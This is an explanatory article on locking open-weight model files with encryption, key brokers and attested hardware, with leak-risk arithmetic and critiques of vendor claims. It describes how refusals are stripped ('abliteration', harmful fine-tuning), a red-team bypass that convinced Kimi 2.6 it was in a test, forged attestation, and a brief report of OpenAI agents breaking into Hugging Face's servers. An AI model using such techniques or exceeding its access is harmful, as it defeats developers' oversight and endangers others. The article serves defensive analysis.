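# Combining encrypted model distribution with safety controls on use in open-weight AI

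## What open weights allow and what control over use requires

An open-weight model is an artificial-intelligence model whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and change them. With most commercial chatbots, the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and answers requests over the internet, so it can filter those requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Several proposals combine features of both approaches. The developer distributes the parameters in encrypted or otherwise locked form, and people run the model on their own machines, but rules on its use still hold. Whether that can work depends on what a model file is, which controls a host actually has, and the fact that a processor normally has to be able to read the numbers it works with.

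### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, software runs through many examples and adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. The trained model is stored as one or more large files of numbers, with a little code that describes how to arrange them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes, which a good personal computer can hold. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes and needs many data-centre chips. Users can shrink either model by quantization, which stores each number less precisely.

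To run a model locally, a user typically downloads the file, and an inference program copies the weights into the memory of a graphics processor. The program splits the user's prompt into short pieces called tokens, passes them through the model's layers of arithmetic, picks a next token, adds it to the text and repeats. None of these steps requires the developer. "Locally" here also includes rented machines. The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, pointed out in a 2024 report that people can run open weights on their own hardware or on a cloud service, in both cases without sharing data with the developer. Hospitals and banks care a good deal about keeping their data private in this way.

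Whoever controls the machine running an open-weight model also controls the inference program. They can log every intermediate value, skip a step, or retrain the weights on new examples (fine-tuning). White-box access is this ability to read and change both the parameters and the code that runs them. It makes open models useful to researchers but also makes their use hard to control.

### Open, closed and encrypted releases

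Users of a closed-weight model send text to the developer's service and get text back, usually through a website or a programming interface (API), while users of an open-weight model can download the file containing its parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines open-weight models solely by the public's ability to download the parameters. Open source requires more than open weights, including information about training data under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the required information.

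Developers already use some partial controls. According to Tse et al., Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access and opened the API, and it released the full weights only after the safety evaluations. Other developers require users to fill in a form before downloading and approve applicants one by one. These arrangements control who gets the file and when, but an approved user still receives ordinary, readable weights.

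In an encrypted release, the developer distributes the weights as ciphertext, scrambled data that people can use only under conditions the developer sets. The developer may make the ciphertext as public as any open model, but does not publish the key or whatever serves as one.

### What a host can control

The table lists the controls a company has when it runs a model as a service, and what happens to each one when the company publishes a bare weight file instead.

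| Control | What the host does | With a bare weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline certain requests | Still in the file, but users can remove them |
| Safety classifiers | Runs a separate model that labels prompts and answers as allowed or forbidden | Absent, or an optional extra that users can leave out |
| Identity checks | Asks who customers are before serving them | Possible at the first download, not when copies change hands |
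| Monitoring across requests | Looks for patterns over many requests and accounts | Lost |
| Account bans | Cuts off a user who breaks the rules | Lost |
| Updates | Changes the model or its filters for everyone at once | Voluntary: users can keep the old version |
| Withdrawal | Switches the model off | Lost for every copy already downloaded |

Refusals are the only control in the table that sits in the weights, and they are easy to remove. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples. Another method, "abliteration", edits a model so that it stops refusing anything. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000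 models. The average user's skill matters little, because one competent team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else to download. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data is more durable, but it takes a capability away from all users and sets no rule on use.

Controls on hosted models also fail. Users get closed models to answer requests they are trained to refuse, and some hosts sell fine-tuning services that can override the safety training. The security firm Mindgard bypassed the refusals of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi 2.6 without changing the weights, by interfering with its system instructions and persuading it that it was in a test environment. A similar method might well work on a hosted model, but the host has a chance to notice and respond, whereas the developer of a downloaded model may never learn of it. Filters can also block legitimate work.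 CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, guardrails on leading closed models misidentified Hugging Face's reverse-engineering work as an attack and blocked it, and the company turned to open-weight models for its investigation.

Many people who run open models add filters, rate limits and human review. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, advises businesses to add these safeguards because those run by the original provider "are no longer universally enforceable". But a bank that filters what its staff ask is protecting itself and can stop at any time. It is harder to build a control that keeps working even when the owner of the machine wants to remove it.

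### A release that nobody can take back

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. The NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server from which anyone could remove it. Taking a model off the main download sites still has some effect, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends it to slow the model's spread and steer users towards a safer replacement. Legal takedowns also work better against the largest models, which mostly run in commercial data centres. Neither measure removes copies on private disks, so a developer that discovers a dangerous capability after release has to rely on other people's defences.

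In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts, which it could do because Claude runs on a closed system that it oversees. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK institute that the leading open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. In December DeepSeek, the Chinese company that did more than most to make open weights popular, published conditions for its future releases. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), a model that reaches the global frontier in a risk area such as cyberattacks or biological weapons may not be released as weights unless the company has documented a sufficient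 margin of safety. DeepSeek will judge its website and API separately because, as Inc. Russia summarises the reasoning, a company can control requests and update protections on a hosted service but loses much of that ability once others run the model themselves. A frontier model could therefore end up available only as a service, though an encrypted release, if it worked, would be another option.

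The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects as misguided the idea that open models are inherently dangerous. In July, more than 70 companies signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open models, though Anthropic's chief executive disputed its safety argument. Cato's view looks right for the great majority of open models. The case for controls on use concerns the few whose capabilities in dangerous fields approach the frontier, which are also the models Tse and colleagues address.

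### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key. Engineers distinguish between encrypting data at rest, in transit and in use. Encryption at rest protects a file on a disk if someone steals the disk, and encryption in transit protects data from anyone listening as it moves between two computers. Both are routine and take little computation, but they protect only against outsiders. The recipient must have the key to use the data, so neither lets a developer limit what the recipient does with it.

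Encryption in use keeps data protected while a processor computes with them. A toy model with a single weight shows why this is hard. Let the weight be *w* = 3 and the input *x* = 5, so the correct answer is *wx* = 15. The developer hides the weight by adding a secret number *k* = 40 and publishes only *c* = *w* + *k* = 43. The user's machine can compute *cx* = 215, but someone who knows *k* must then subtract *kx* = 200 to get 15.

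If the user's software contains *k*, the user can find it and work out that *w* = 43 − 40 = 3. If the developer's server does the subtraction, the user needs the developer at every step and the model is half hosted again. (With one weight the answer itself gives the secret away, since 15 divided by 5 is 3. A real model mixes billions of weights through non-linear steps, and a single answer reveals very little about any of them.)

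Without further protection, the decrypted weights sit in ordinary memory whenever the model runs, and the machine's owner can copy them. If a copy is posted online, the weights are openly available and nobody can take them back. There are ways around this, but all are resource-intensive or fragile to some degree. A manufacturer can seal the key *k* inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Homomorphic encryption allows the whole computation to run on encrypted data, but the output is also encrypted, and someone with the key has to decrypt it. Program obfuscation tries to rewrite the model so that it still works but its inner logic stays hidden.

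A published encrypted file is just as permanent, so people can store it and wait for the cipher to fail. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries already do this with other data, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the government of unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. How serious those weaknesses are is unclear, and the NSA and two other government bodies said that recent AI advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". For model weights, stored ciphertext is probably a smaller worry than the readable copy in memory, which is a problem from the first day. Mozilla puts the lag between closed and open models at about four months. If anything like that persists, by the time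 a file has stayed encrypted for five years, others will long since have published models with the same abilities.

### Checking at the door and checking each request

A load-time control is a check made once, before the weights are decrypted. Tse and colleagues mention such schemes, in which a model runs only after an authorised decryption step, but say that nobody has yet demonstrated one at the scale of a frontier model. Suppose a biology laboratory passes the check and receives its key. The model then answers whatever anyone in the building types, whether the question concerns crop disease or a nerve agent, because the check happens only once, before anyone asks a question.

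A usage-level control applies to individual requests, outputs or patterns of use. The standard example is a guard model, a safety classifier that screens each prompt before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. It could let the crop question through and stop the other one. Users cannot access the guard model on a hosted service, but those who run the model on their own machines can delete the few lines of the inference program that call it. The UK AI Security Institute says that users can disable such add-ons "trivially".

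The guard can judge content but is easy to skip, whereas the check that is hard to skip cannot. To combine them, a designer has to make the weights usable only through the guard. Even then, some misuse would get through, because a patient user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces. A host can look for this pattern across weeks and accounts, while a guard on an isolated machine can draw on at most that machine's history.

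### Five questions for any mechanism

Proposals in this field use the words "open" and "secure" loosely, and the same five questions help to pin each of them down.

1. Can anyone obtain and run the model without asking? With a bare file the answer is yes. Any approval step, however generous, shuts out the people whom the developer has no time or wish to vet.

2. Does it work without contact with the developer? Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal at all. A model that needs a key once, at installation, could still serve them. One that needs permission for every request could not, and it would stop for everybody if the developer went out of business.

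3. Can the user inspect and modify the weights? With ordinary open models this comes free with the ability to run them. Encryption separates the two. Someone may be able to run a locked model all day and still be unable to study its internals or fine-tune it for a language that the developer ignored.

4. Can the control judge the content of a request, or only who is asking and where the machine is? A rule about persons and places treats every request from an approved laboratory alike. A rule about content can tell them apart, with mistakes of the kind that Hugging Face ran into.

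5. Does one failure undo it for everyone? When a user tricks a hosted model, the host can repair the filter the same afternoon. When someone extracts the weights from a locked file, they can give them to the whole world. Separate keys for separate customers do not help here, since every key opens the same weights. The design has to withstand the most capable attacker anywhere, and an ordinary customer is a poor test of it.

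For a bare weight file, the answer to the first three questions is yes, and the last two don't apply because the file has no enforceable control. For a hosted service, the answer to the first three is no, but the operator can judge content and repair most failures. The third and fourth questions are the hardest to satisfy together, because a user who is free to rewrite the weights and the code around them can also rewrite the control.

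## Encrypted model files and the release of keys

The most direct way to lock a model is to encrypt its file, let anyone download the ciphertext and give the key only to approved people. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Huawei and two Chinese universities, describes a file format for this. The format is meant more to protect trade secrets than to prevent misuse. Companies fine-tune open models on confidential medical, legal or financial data and want to share the result with only some people. The cryptography is the same whatever the motive, so the format is also a fair test of what encryption alone could do for a developer who wants to enforce safety rules.

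### A readable header and locked tensors

CryptoTensors extends Safetensors, a widely used format for model weights that Hugging Face introduced. Safetensors files hold only data, unlike files in the older Python format pickle, which can contain code that runs when they are opened. A Safetensors file begins with a readable text header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of every tensor (a block of weights, usually one matrix), followed by the weights. An inference program can use these positions to load one matrix from a 60-gigabyte file without reading the rest.

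Encrypting the whole file would hide the header too, and a program would then have to decrypt everything before it could find anything. Zhu and colleagues therefore leave the header readable and encrypt only the tensors. Each tensor gets its own random data key. A master key then encrypts, or "wraps", all the data keys, and the wrapped keys go into the header. For one matrix *W* with data key *d* and master key *m*, the file contains

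*C* = Enc(*d*, *W*) and *K* = Enc(*m*, *d*).

Someone who has *m* recovers *d* from *K*, and then *W* from *C*. Without *m*, both look like noise.

Wrapping lets the owner change the master key by re-encrypting only the short data keys, not the tens of gigabytes of weights. Anyone who kept the old file and the old master key, such as an earlier customer, can still open the model. Encrypting all 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, adds only about 178 kilobytes to a model of more than 60 gigabytes.

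The header also records where to find the keys, which may be a local file, a web address or a key broker, a server that releases keys when stated conditions are met. It contains two access policies written in Rego, a language for rules that software can evaluate. The program that loads the model evaluates the local policy on the user's machine, and the broker evaluates the remote policy before it releases the master key. A digital signature covers the whole header, so that nobody can change a policy undetected.

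All this leaves the file's layout unchanged. An ordinary Safetensors program can open an encrypted file without an error, but it loads ciphertext as the weights, so the model is useless. Anyone can still read the names and shapes of the tensors, which reveal much of the model's architecture. That might concern a company with a novel design, but it matters little if the aim is to stop people from running the model.

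### From download to running model

Loading an encrypted file takes five steps.

1. The loader reads the header and looks for the entry on keys. If there is none, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
2. It fetches the signing key from the place given in the header and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the policies or the wrapped keys.
3. It evaluates the local policy. For this it may collect facts about the machine, such as a device identifier.
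4. It obtains the master key. If a broker holds the key, the loader opens a secure connection and sends the header together with the facts about the machine. The broker checks the signature for itself, evaluates the remote policy and, if the request passes, sends back the master key.
5. It unwraps the data keys and decrypts each tensor the first time the inference program asks for it. The decrypted copy stays in memory, so later requests skip the decryption.

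Steps 2 and 3 run on the user's own machine, in software that the user can change. The signature check protects an honest user from a file that someone else has tampered with. The local policy does not stop a user who has the master key and edits the loader. The public CryptoTensors library is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to edit it.

The developer's control therefore depends on step 4, the only check that runs on a machine the user does not own. Even there, the broker relies on a report from the user's machine. A user can forge a device identifier in software, and forgery becomes hard only when the hardware signs the report (remote attestation).

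Step 4 is also the least finished part. Zhu and colleagues built and timed the file format, but they leave a demonstration with a working broker for future work. Version 0.2 of the public CryptoTensors library takes keys from environment variables, from files or directly from the calling program, and has an interface that lets a company connect its own broker. In the library's source code, if the user supplies a key directly, the loader uses it and does not look for one elsewhere. This is convenient for an honest customer, but it also lets anyone who obtains the master key load the model without contacting the broker.

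### What encryption does to speed

Zhu and colleagues tested six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and a 7,200-rpm hard disk. They do not name the processor or the accelerators that ran the models. They loaded each model in two common inference programs, Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, first from a plain Safetensors file and then from a fully encrypted one. The table gives results for the smallest model, the largest and one in between.

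| Model | Program | Load time, plain (s) | Load time, encrypted (s) | Tokens per second, plain | Tokens per second, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Transformers | 1.2 | 2.7 | 23.2 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Transformers | 4.6 | 25.6 | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Transformers | 21.2 | 107.7 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | vLLM | 0.3 | 2.1 | 197.2 | 193.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | vLLM | 1.7 | 27.1 | 115.9 | 112.9 |
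| Qwen3-32B | vLLM | 7.6 | 111.9 | 43.1 | 42.9 |

Loading becomes much slower, but the speed of text generation hardly changes. For vLLM, Zhu and colleagues report that loading is about eight times slower on average, but the six pairs of figures in their table give an average of about thirteen times.

A plain load of more than 60 gigabytes took 7.6 seconds, but even a fast hard disk would need about four minutes to read that much. The operating system had almost certainly kept the files in memory from earlier runs. On a first load from a slow disk, reading would take most of the time, and encryption would add a much smaller share.

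Decryption accounts for little of the delay. When the researchers loaded a single tensor of about 300 megabytes in PyTorch, the whole load took 0.41 seconds, of which decryption took 0.06. Copying data within memory and wrapping the result for Python took nearly all the rest. At that rate, decrypting the entire 32-billion-parameter model would take about 12 seconds, so better engineering could remove most of the extra minute and a half. The current version of the library already passes decrypted data to Python without a further copy. The delay is negligible for a server that runs for weeks, but someone who opens a model to ask one question will notice it.

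The format also allows an owner to encrypt only some of the tensors. Encrypting a random tenth of the tensors in Qwen3-8B made saving the file only about 5% slower, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that owners could encrypt just the proprietary or fine-tuned parts and still get strong confidentiality. Their experiment does not test that claim, because it measured only time and memory, not what an attacker could do with the unencrypted tensors. If the encrypted part is a fine-tuned layer of a public model, an attacker could start by replacing it with the original public layer. That would lose the fine-tuning but might restore most of the model's general ability, which is often what a safety rule is meant to control.

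### What an approved user is left holding

Once the model has loaded, its weights are no longer encrypted, so it runs at full speed and copying the weights takes no special skill. The library's loading function returns the decrypted tensors to the user's program, and its saving function writes a plain Safetensors file unless the user asks for encryption. An approved user can therefore make an unencrypted copy of the model with two documented commands. The library wipes the data keys from memory after use, which is a sensible precaution against other attackers but makes no difference to a user who already has the weights.

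Alternatively, the user can keep the master key, which is only 32 bytes long for the cipher in these tests. Owners can place the encrypted file on a public model hub, which Zhu and colleagues present as an advantage. This does help distribution, but it also means that everyone who wants the model may already have the encrypted file. A leaker would then only have to share the key instead of uploading 60 gigabytes.

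All of this is consistent with the paper's threat model, in which an attacker can inspect and copy the whole file but does not have the keys. Zhu and colleagues also assume that the broker is trustworthy, and they treat the protection of the broker and the delivery of keys as out of scope. That boundary is reasonable for a file format, but it does not support the larger claim in their conclusion that the format provides for the "controlled use" of a model.

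The policies are applied when the model is loaded and do not screen prompts. Suppose a remote policy releases the key only to a particular university until the end of the year. A researcher there loads the model in March and saves an unencrypted copy. The following January, the broker no longer releases the key, but the copy still works. By then the researcher may also have removed the model's refusals, since an approved user has the same white-box access as the user of any open model.

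Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* points out that a customer who runs a developer's model on its own machines can extract the weights without the developer's knowledge. Mithril develops secure-hardware deployments, so it has a commercial interest in making this point.

### The odds of a single leak

If any approved user can leak the model, the developer has to ask how likely it is that one of them will. Suppose there are *n* key holders and each leaks, at some time in the model's useful life, with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them keep the secret is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

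1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 1,000 key holders and a probability of 0.1% each, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 0.1% is illustrative and quite optimistic, since it means that on average 999 out of 1,000 customers never sell the weights, lose them to a hacker or upload them by mistake.

| Key holders | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.1% | Chance of a leak if *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
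| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

With 1,000 customers, the risk of a leak stays below 5% only if each customer's chance of leaking is less than about one in 19,500.

A software company can tolerate one dishonest customer in a thousand because the other 999 keep paying, but a single customer who leaks the model defeats a safety control almost completely. Anyone can then use the leaked copy, including people the developer turned away, and it works as well as the original. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open weights can spread irreversibly, and the same is true of an encrypted model after a leak.

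The independence assumption may not hold, and some kinds of clustering help the developer. Suppose the 1,000 key holders work in 50 organisations, and the 20 people in each organisation share one server, so that either all of their copies leak or none do. If each server leaks with probability 0.1%, the chance of at least one leak falls to about 5%.

But leaks can also have a common cause that adds to the risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone breaks into the broker and takes the master key, whatever the customers do. This raises the total risk only from 63% to 65% with 1,000 customers, but from 1% to nearly 6% with ten, where most of the risk then comes from the broker. A developer who shares a model with a handful of trusted partners should therefore worry mainly about its own key server, which is the part that the CryptoTensors threat model assumes can be trusted.

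The formula also treats leaks as random. An intelligence service that wants the weights can apply for a key through a respectable front company or look for the approved customer with the worst security, so an average over all customers underestimates the risk from such an attacker.

Marking each customer's copy with small changes to the weights would help somewhat, because a leaked copy could then be traced to its source. Zhu and colleagues call watermarking passive because it can help to detect a theft but cannot prevent unauthorised use. That is true of a copy that has already leaked, but a customer who expects to be found out may be more careful. If marking cut each customer's probability of leaking the model from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 customers would drop from 63% to 9.5%.

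Marks that trace a leak to a customer have to be in the weights themselves. Giving each customer a different master key takes almost no extra work, but the data keys it protects are the same for everybody, so a leaker can publish those without revealing where they came from. Marking the weights requires a different file for each customer, or at least different versions of some tensors. If a hacker steals a marked copy, the mark identifies the customer it was stolen from, not the hacker.

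### Earlier encrypted formats

Developers could encrypt models before CryptoTensors, but with much the same limit. With OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, developers encrypt a model using outside tools such as OpenSSL, and their application must decrypt it into memory before the toolkit can load it. OpenVINO's *Model Security*, a blog post with sample code, warns that this method protects a model only on disk. Microsoft's *Use encrypted models with Windows ML* describes a similar technique, in which an app keeps the model encrypted in storage and decrypts it in memory just before use. The app's developer chooses the encryption method.

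The cloud company CoreWeave offers a format called Tensorizer, designed mainly to load models onto graphics processors quickly. Tensorizer can encrypt tensors with a key read from a file or derived from a password, and vLLM's *Loading Models with CoreWeave’s Tensorizer* lists encryption among the supported features. Zhu and colleagues object that its key management is limited and that it suits cloud services better than other settings. Their own contribution is mostly convenience, because the file itself contains the policies and the directions for finding keys, and existing programs can load it with little or no change.

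Intel's Security Add-on for OpenVINO tried to protect the model in memory as well as on disk. According to Intel's *Secured AI Model Inferencing at the Edge*, it checked licences and ran the model service inside a trusted execution environment. Intel has since stopped developing the add-on.

### Whom a locked file keeps out

File encryption protects the model in storage and in transit, even from a storage company's staff. As long as the key stays secret and the cipher is unbroken, people who never had the key cannot run the model, however skilled they are. The signature and the encryption also reveal tampering, so approved users who have good reason to trust the signing key can be fairly sure that nobody has swapped in altered weights.

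Issuing keys in stages also gives a developer time to find dangerous capabilities. It can issue the first 20 keys, watch what happens and stop if such a capability appears. On the assumptions above, there is about a 2% chance that one of those 20 customers has leaked or will leak the model. If no dangerous capability appears, the developer can issue more keys, or publish the master key and make the release an ordinary open one.

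Approved users keep most of the benefits of open models. Once they have the key, they can study the weights, fine-tune them and work without any connection to the developer. Everyone else has to request access first. The system works like the download forms that some developers already use, except that an intercepted file cannot be used without the key.

To get more protection from the same encryption, a developer would have to deliver the key somewhere the customer can use it but not read it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a design like this. The weights travel as an encrypted container image, a standard package for cloud software, and remain unusable until they reach a trusted execution environment that has proved its identity.

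## Keys released only to attested hardware

Red Hat's design uses confidential computing, in which trusted execution environments (TEEs) hide data from whoever runs the machine. In an encrypted release, a TEE on the customer's own machine receives the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. The developer also needs remote attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about what is running inside it. Without that statement, the key broker could not distinguish a real TEE from an ordinary program the customer wrote to imitate one.

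### Isolation on processors and GPUs

On an ordinary server, the operating system can access every program's memory, as can the hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual machines. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) removes this access for individual virtual machines by having the processor encrypt their memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never hold. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Arm has one too.

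*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists three properties of such an environment. Outsiders cannot read its memory, the hardware detects any attempt to alter that memory, and the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if any byte of the software does.

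A TEE on the main processor alone would not help much, because the weights would become readable as soon as they moved to the graphics processor (GPU). NVIDIA therefore added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs, beginning with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode the GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts its traffic with the main processor and signs its own attestation report. GPUs working together can also encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between them.

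### One key release, step by step

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, released Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for this kind of key release. The developer preview includes a specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the exchange between the customer's machine and the broker, which runs roughly as follows.

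1. The customer starts the protected workload, meaning the inference program and everything it needs inside the TEE. The workload asks the broker for a challenge, a number *n* that is valid only once.
2. The processor signs a report that contains *n*, the measurement *m* of the running software and a public transport key *t*. Only the workload inside the TEE holds the private half of *t*.
3. If the developer requires a protected GPU, the GPU signs a report as well.
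4. The broker checks that the certificates lead back to a source it trusts, that the signatures are valid, that nobody has revoked the certificates and that the evidence is fresh. It also compares the evidence with the conditions the developer has signed.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key *k* so that only this workload can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

With *s* for the chip's secret signing key, the two main messages are

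report = Sign(*s*, (*n*, *m*, *t*)) and reply = Enc(*t*, *k*).

Each of the three values in the report blocks a particular attack. Without *n*, a customer could save a valid report, replace the software and send the old report again. Without *m*, the customer could obtain the key for a genuine chip running a program that writes the weights to disk. Without *t*, the customer could forward a genuine report from a protected server and have the broker send the key to a laptop.

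*A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies, requires the challenge for the GPU's report to be computed from the same inputs as the processor's. Otherwise a customer could pair a protected processor's report with one from a genuine GPU elsewhere, then run the model on an unprotected GPU. A server with eight GPUs must produce eight reports, and if any of them fails, the whole server fails. The draft also requires proof that the chip's debugging functions are off, and recent firmware, so that nobody can reinstall an old version with a known vulnerability.

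The measurement usually covers the software but not the weights, because hashing a file of more than 100 gigabytes at every start would take too long. Spina and colleagues use authenticated encryption, so decryption detects any change to the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in TEEs, computes a tree of hashes over the weight file in advance and puts the top hash in the system's start-up settings, which the measurement covers. The system then checks each block as the inference program reads it and returns an error if even one bit has changed. Either method would stop a customer from secretly replacing the developer's weights with a modified version.

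### Software that must not leak

The developer decides exactly which software may receive the key by approving particular measurements. That software has to prevent the customer from extracting the weights as well as run them. If the developer approves an image that includes the ordinary save function of CryptoTensors and lets the customer call it, the customer could save an unencrypted copy of the model even though every attestation check passed.

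Bugs could have the same effect. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a companion to the draft framework, points out that attestation does not make unsafe code safe. Inference programs are large and change often, and every new version has a new hash that the developer must review and approve. If the developer is slow to approve updates, customers stay on old versions with known flaws, but approving updates without much checking may let in a version that leaks. A small program with few features would be safest, though customers would probably find it less useful.

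WCM itself is only a load-time control, although the developer could require the approved software to contain a filter.

### What OPAQUE tested

OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of the toolkit produced identical output across 5,948 files, which suggests that others can check that the published code matches the released toolkit. The hardware runs are the best evidence that the design works with real chips, but the company itself reported them.

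The tests also covered an easier situation than the one the standard is for. In the tests on AMD and Intel servers, a large cloud company had custody of the machines and little reason to steal a test key. A successful run shows that cooperative parties can complete the exchange, but not how well it would protect the weights from a customer who owns the server and wants them.

Anyone can run the public demonstration, but it is much further from real use. According to Help Net Security, the broker and the workload run in the same ordinary Python process, with made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so no TEE is involved. The test suite has 91 cases in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They check the protocol's logic against synthetic root certificates instead of the chip makers' own, and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

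These tests can still catch logic errors, such as a broker that accepts the same challenge twice, without special hardware. But a laptop with no TEE can pass all 91 cases, so a developer who wants to rely on a particular server has to test that server separately.

### When the customer owns the machine

Cloud customers usually buy confidential computing to protect their data from the cloud company. A bank, for example, can process its records in a TEE on a rented server without having to trust the host's administrators. A report on confidential inference by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs adds another party, the model owner, who wants to keep the weights secret. The data owner wants to keep the prompts and answers secret, and neither wants to have to trust anyone else involved.

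In an encrypted release to a customer's own server, the customer both owns the data and hosts the model. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the change of roles this way: "WCM protects the model from the customer." The chips are the same as in the bank's case, but nearly everything else about the setup is different.

| | Bank's data on a rented server | Encrypted model on the customer's server |
|---|---|---|
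| The secret | The bank's records | The developer's weights |
| The likely attacker | The cloud company's software or staff | The customer |
| Who approves the software | The bank | The developer |
| Who guards the building | The cloud company | The customer |

MITRE's threat model was written for the bank's situation. It generally relies on the tenant's own policy to define what the workload should do, but a developer trying to control misuse cannot let the customer set that policy. However, to guard against a malicious insider on the tenant's staff, the framework also lets the platform vendor fix reference values for the operating system and monitoring software that the tenant cannot override. A model developer could take the vendor's place and fix the values for the inference program too.

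The broker must also decide whose signatures to trust. Spina and colleagues distinguish direct evidence, which leads straight to the chip maker's root certificate, from evidence that a cloud company or the chip maker's online service has checked and signed again. One machine may use both, with direct evidence for the processor and a vendor's service for the GPU. If the customer is a cloud company, or a government with power over one, accepting a token from that company's checking service would let the customer vouch for itself, so the developer should insist on direct evidence.

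An attestation report identifies a chip and its software, but does not by itself show whether the chip is in a guarded data centre or on the customer's premises. For an ordinary business that rents its servers, a signature from the cloud company could supply that information, but only if the company can be trusted to give it honestly.

### Physical access

The last row of the table is the hardest problem. MITRE's threat model, which covers systems built on AMD, Intel, Arm and NVIDIA chips, assumes that the attacker may control the hypervisor, host operating system, network and disks, and may stop and restart machines at will. It excludes physical attacks on the chips because the cloud provider's physical security is supposed to deal with them. But when the customer owns the server, the party that might steal the model also controls physical security.

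MITRE notes that attackers often have physical access to embedded devices, such as factory controllers, while a cloud provider controls physical access to its servers. A server in a customer's basement is like an embedded device in this respect, even if it has the same chips as a cloud server.

*Security Model*, from the language model developer Cohere, takes a similar approach. It aims to defend against a malicious host operating system and against insiders at the cloud provider or at Cohere itself. Attacks that need deep physical access remain a risk, as do side channels, which leak secrets through effects such as timing.

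OPAQUE acknowledges published research in which physical attacks defeated the protections of confidential-computing chips. Help Net Security notes that this matters for WCM because a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's signing key. That person could sign a report describing an ordinary computer as an approved TEE. The report would pass all the broker's checks, and the broker would send the model key to an unprotected machine.

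Other vendors sound more confident. Corvex (2026), which runs AI servers for other companies, announced a product called Secure Model Weights in March. Corvex calls the protection "a certainty" and claims that during use the weights are readable only inside "hardware-encrypted GPU memory". The press release includes no test results and does not mention physical attacks.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) contradict the claim that GPU memory is encrypted. Citing an analysis of NVIDIA's design by Gu and colleagues, they write that access controls keep other software and devices out of the GPU's memory, but that the GPU does not encrypt it. Their own measurements are consistent with this but do not prove it. On NVIDIA's B300, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took only about 0.1% longer in confidential mode. Access controls may be enough against a hostile hypervisor, but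 a developer who expects physical attacks has more reason to care whether the weights in GPU memory are encrypted, and should ask for evidence beyond a press release.

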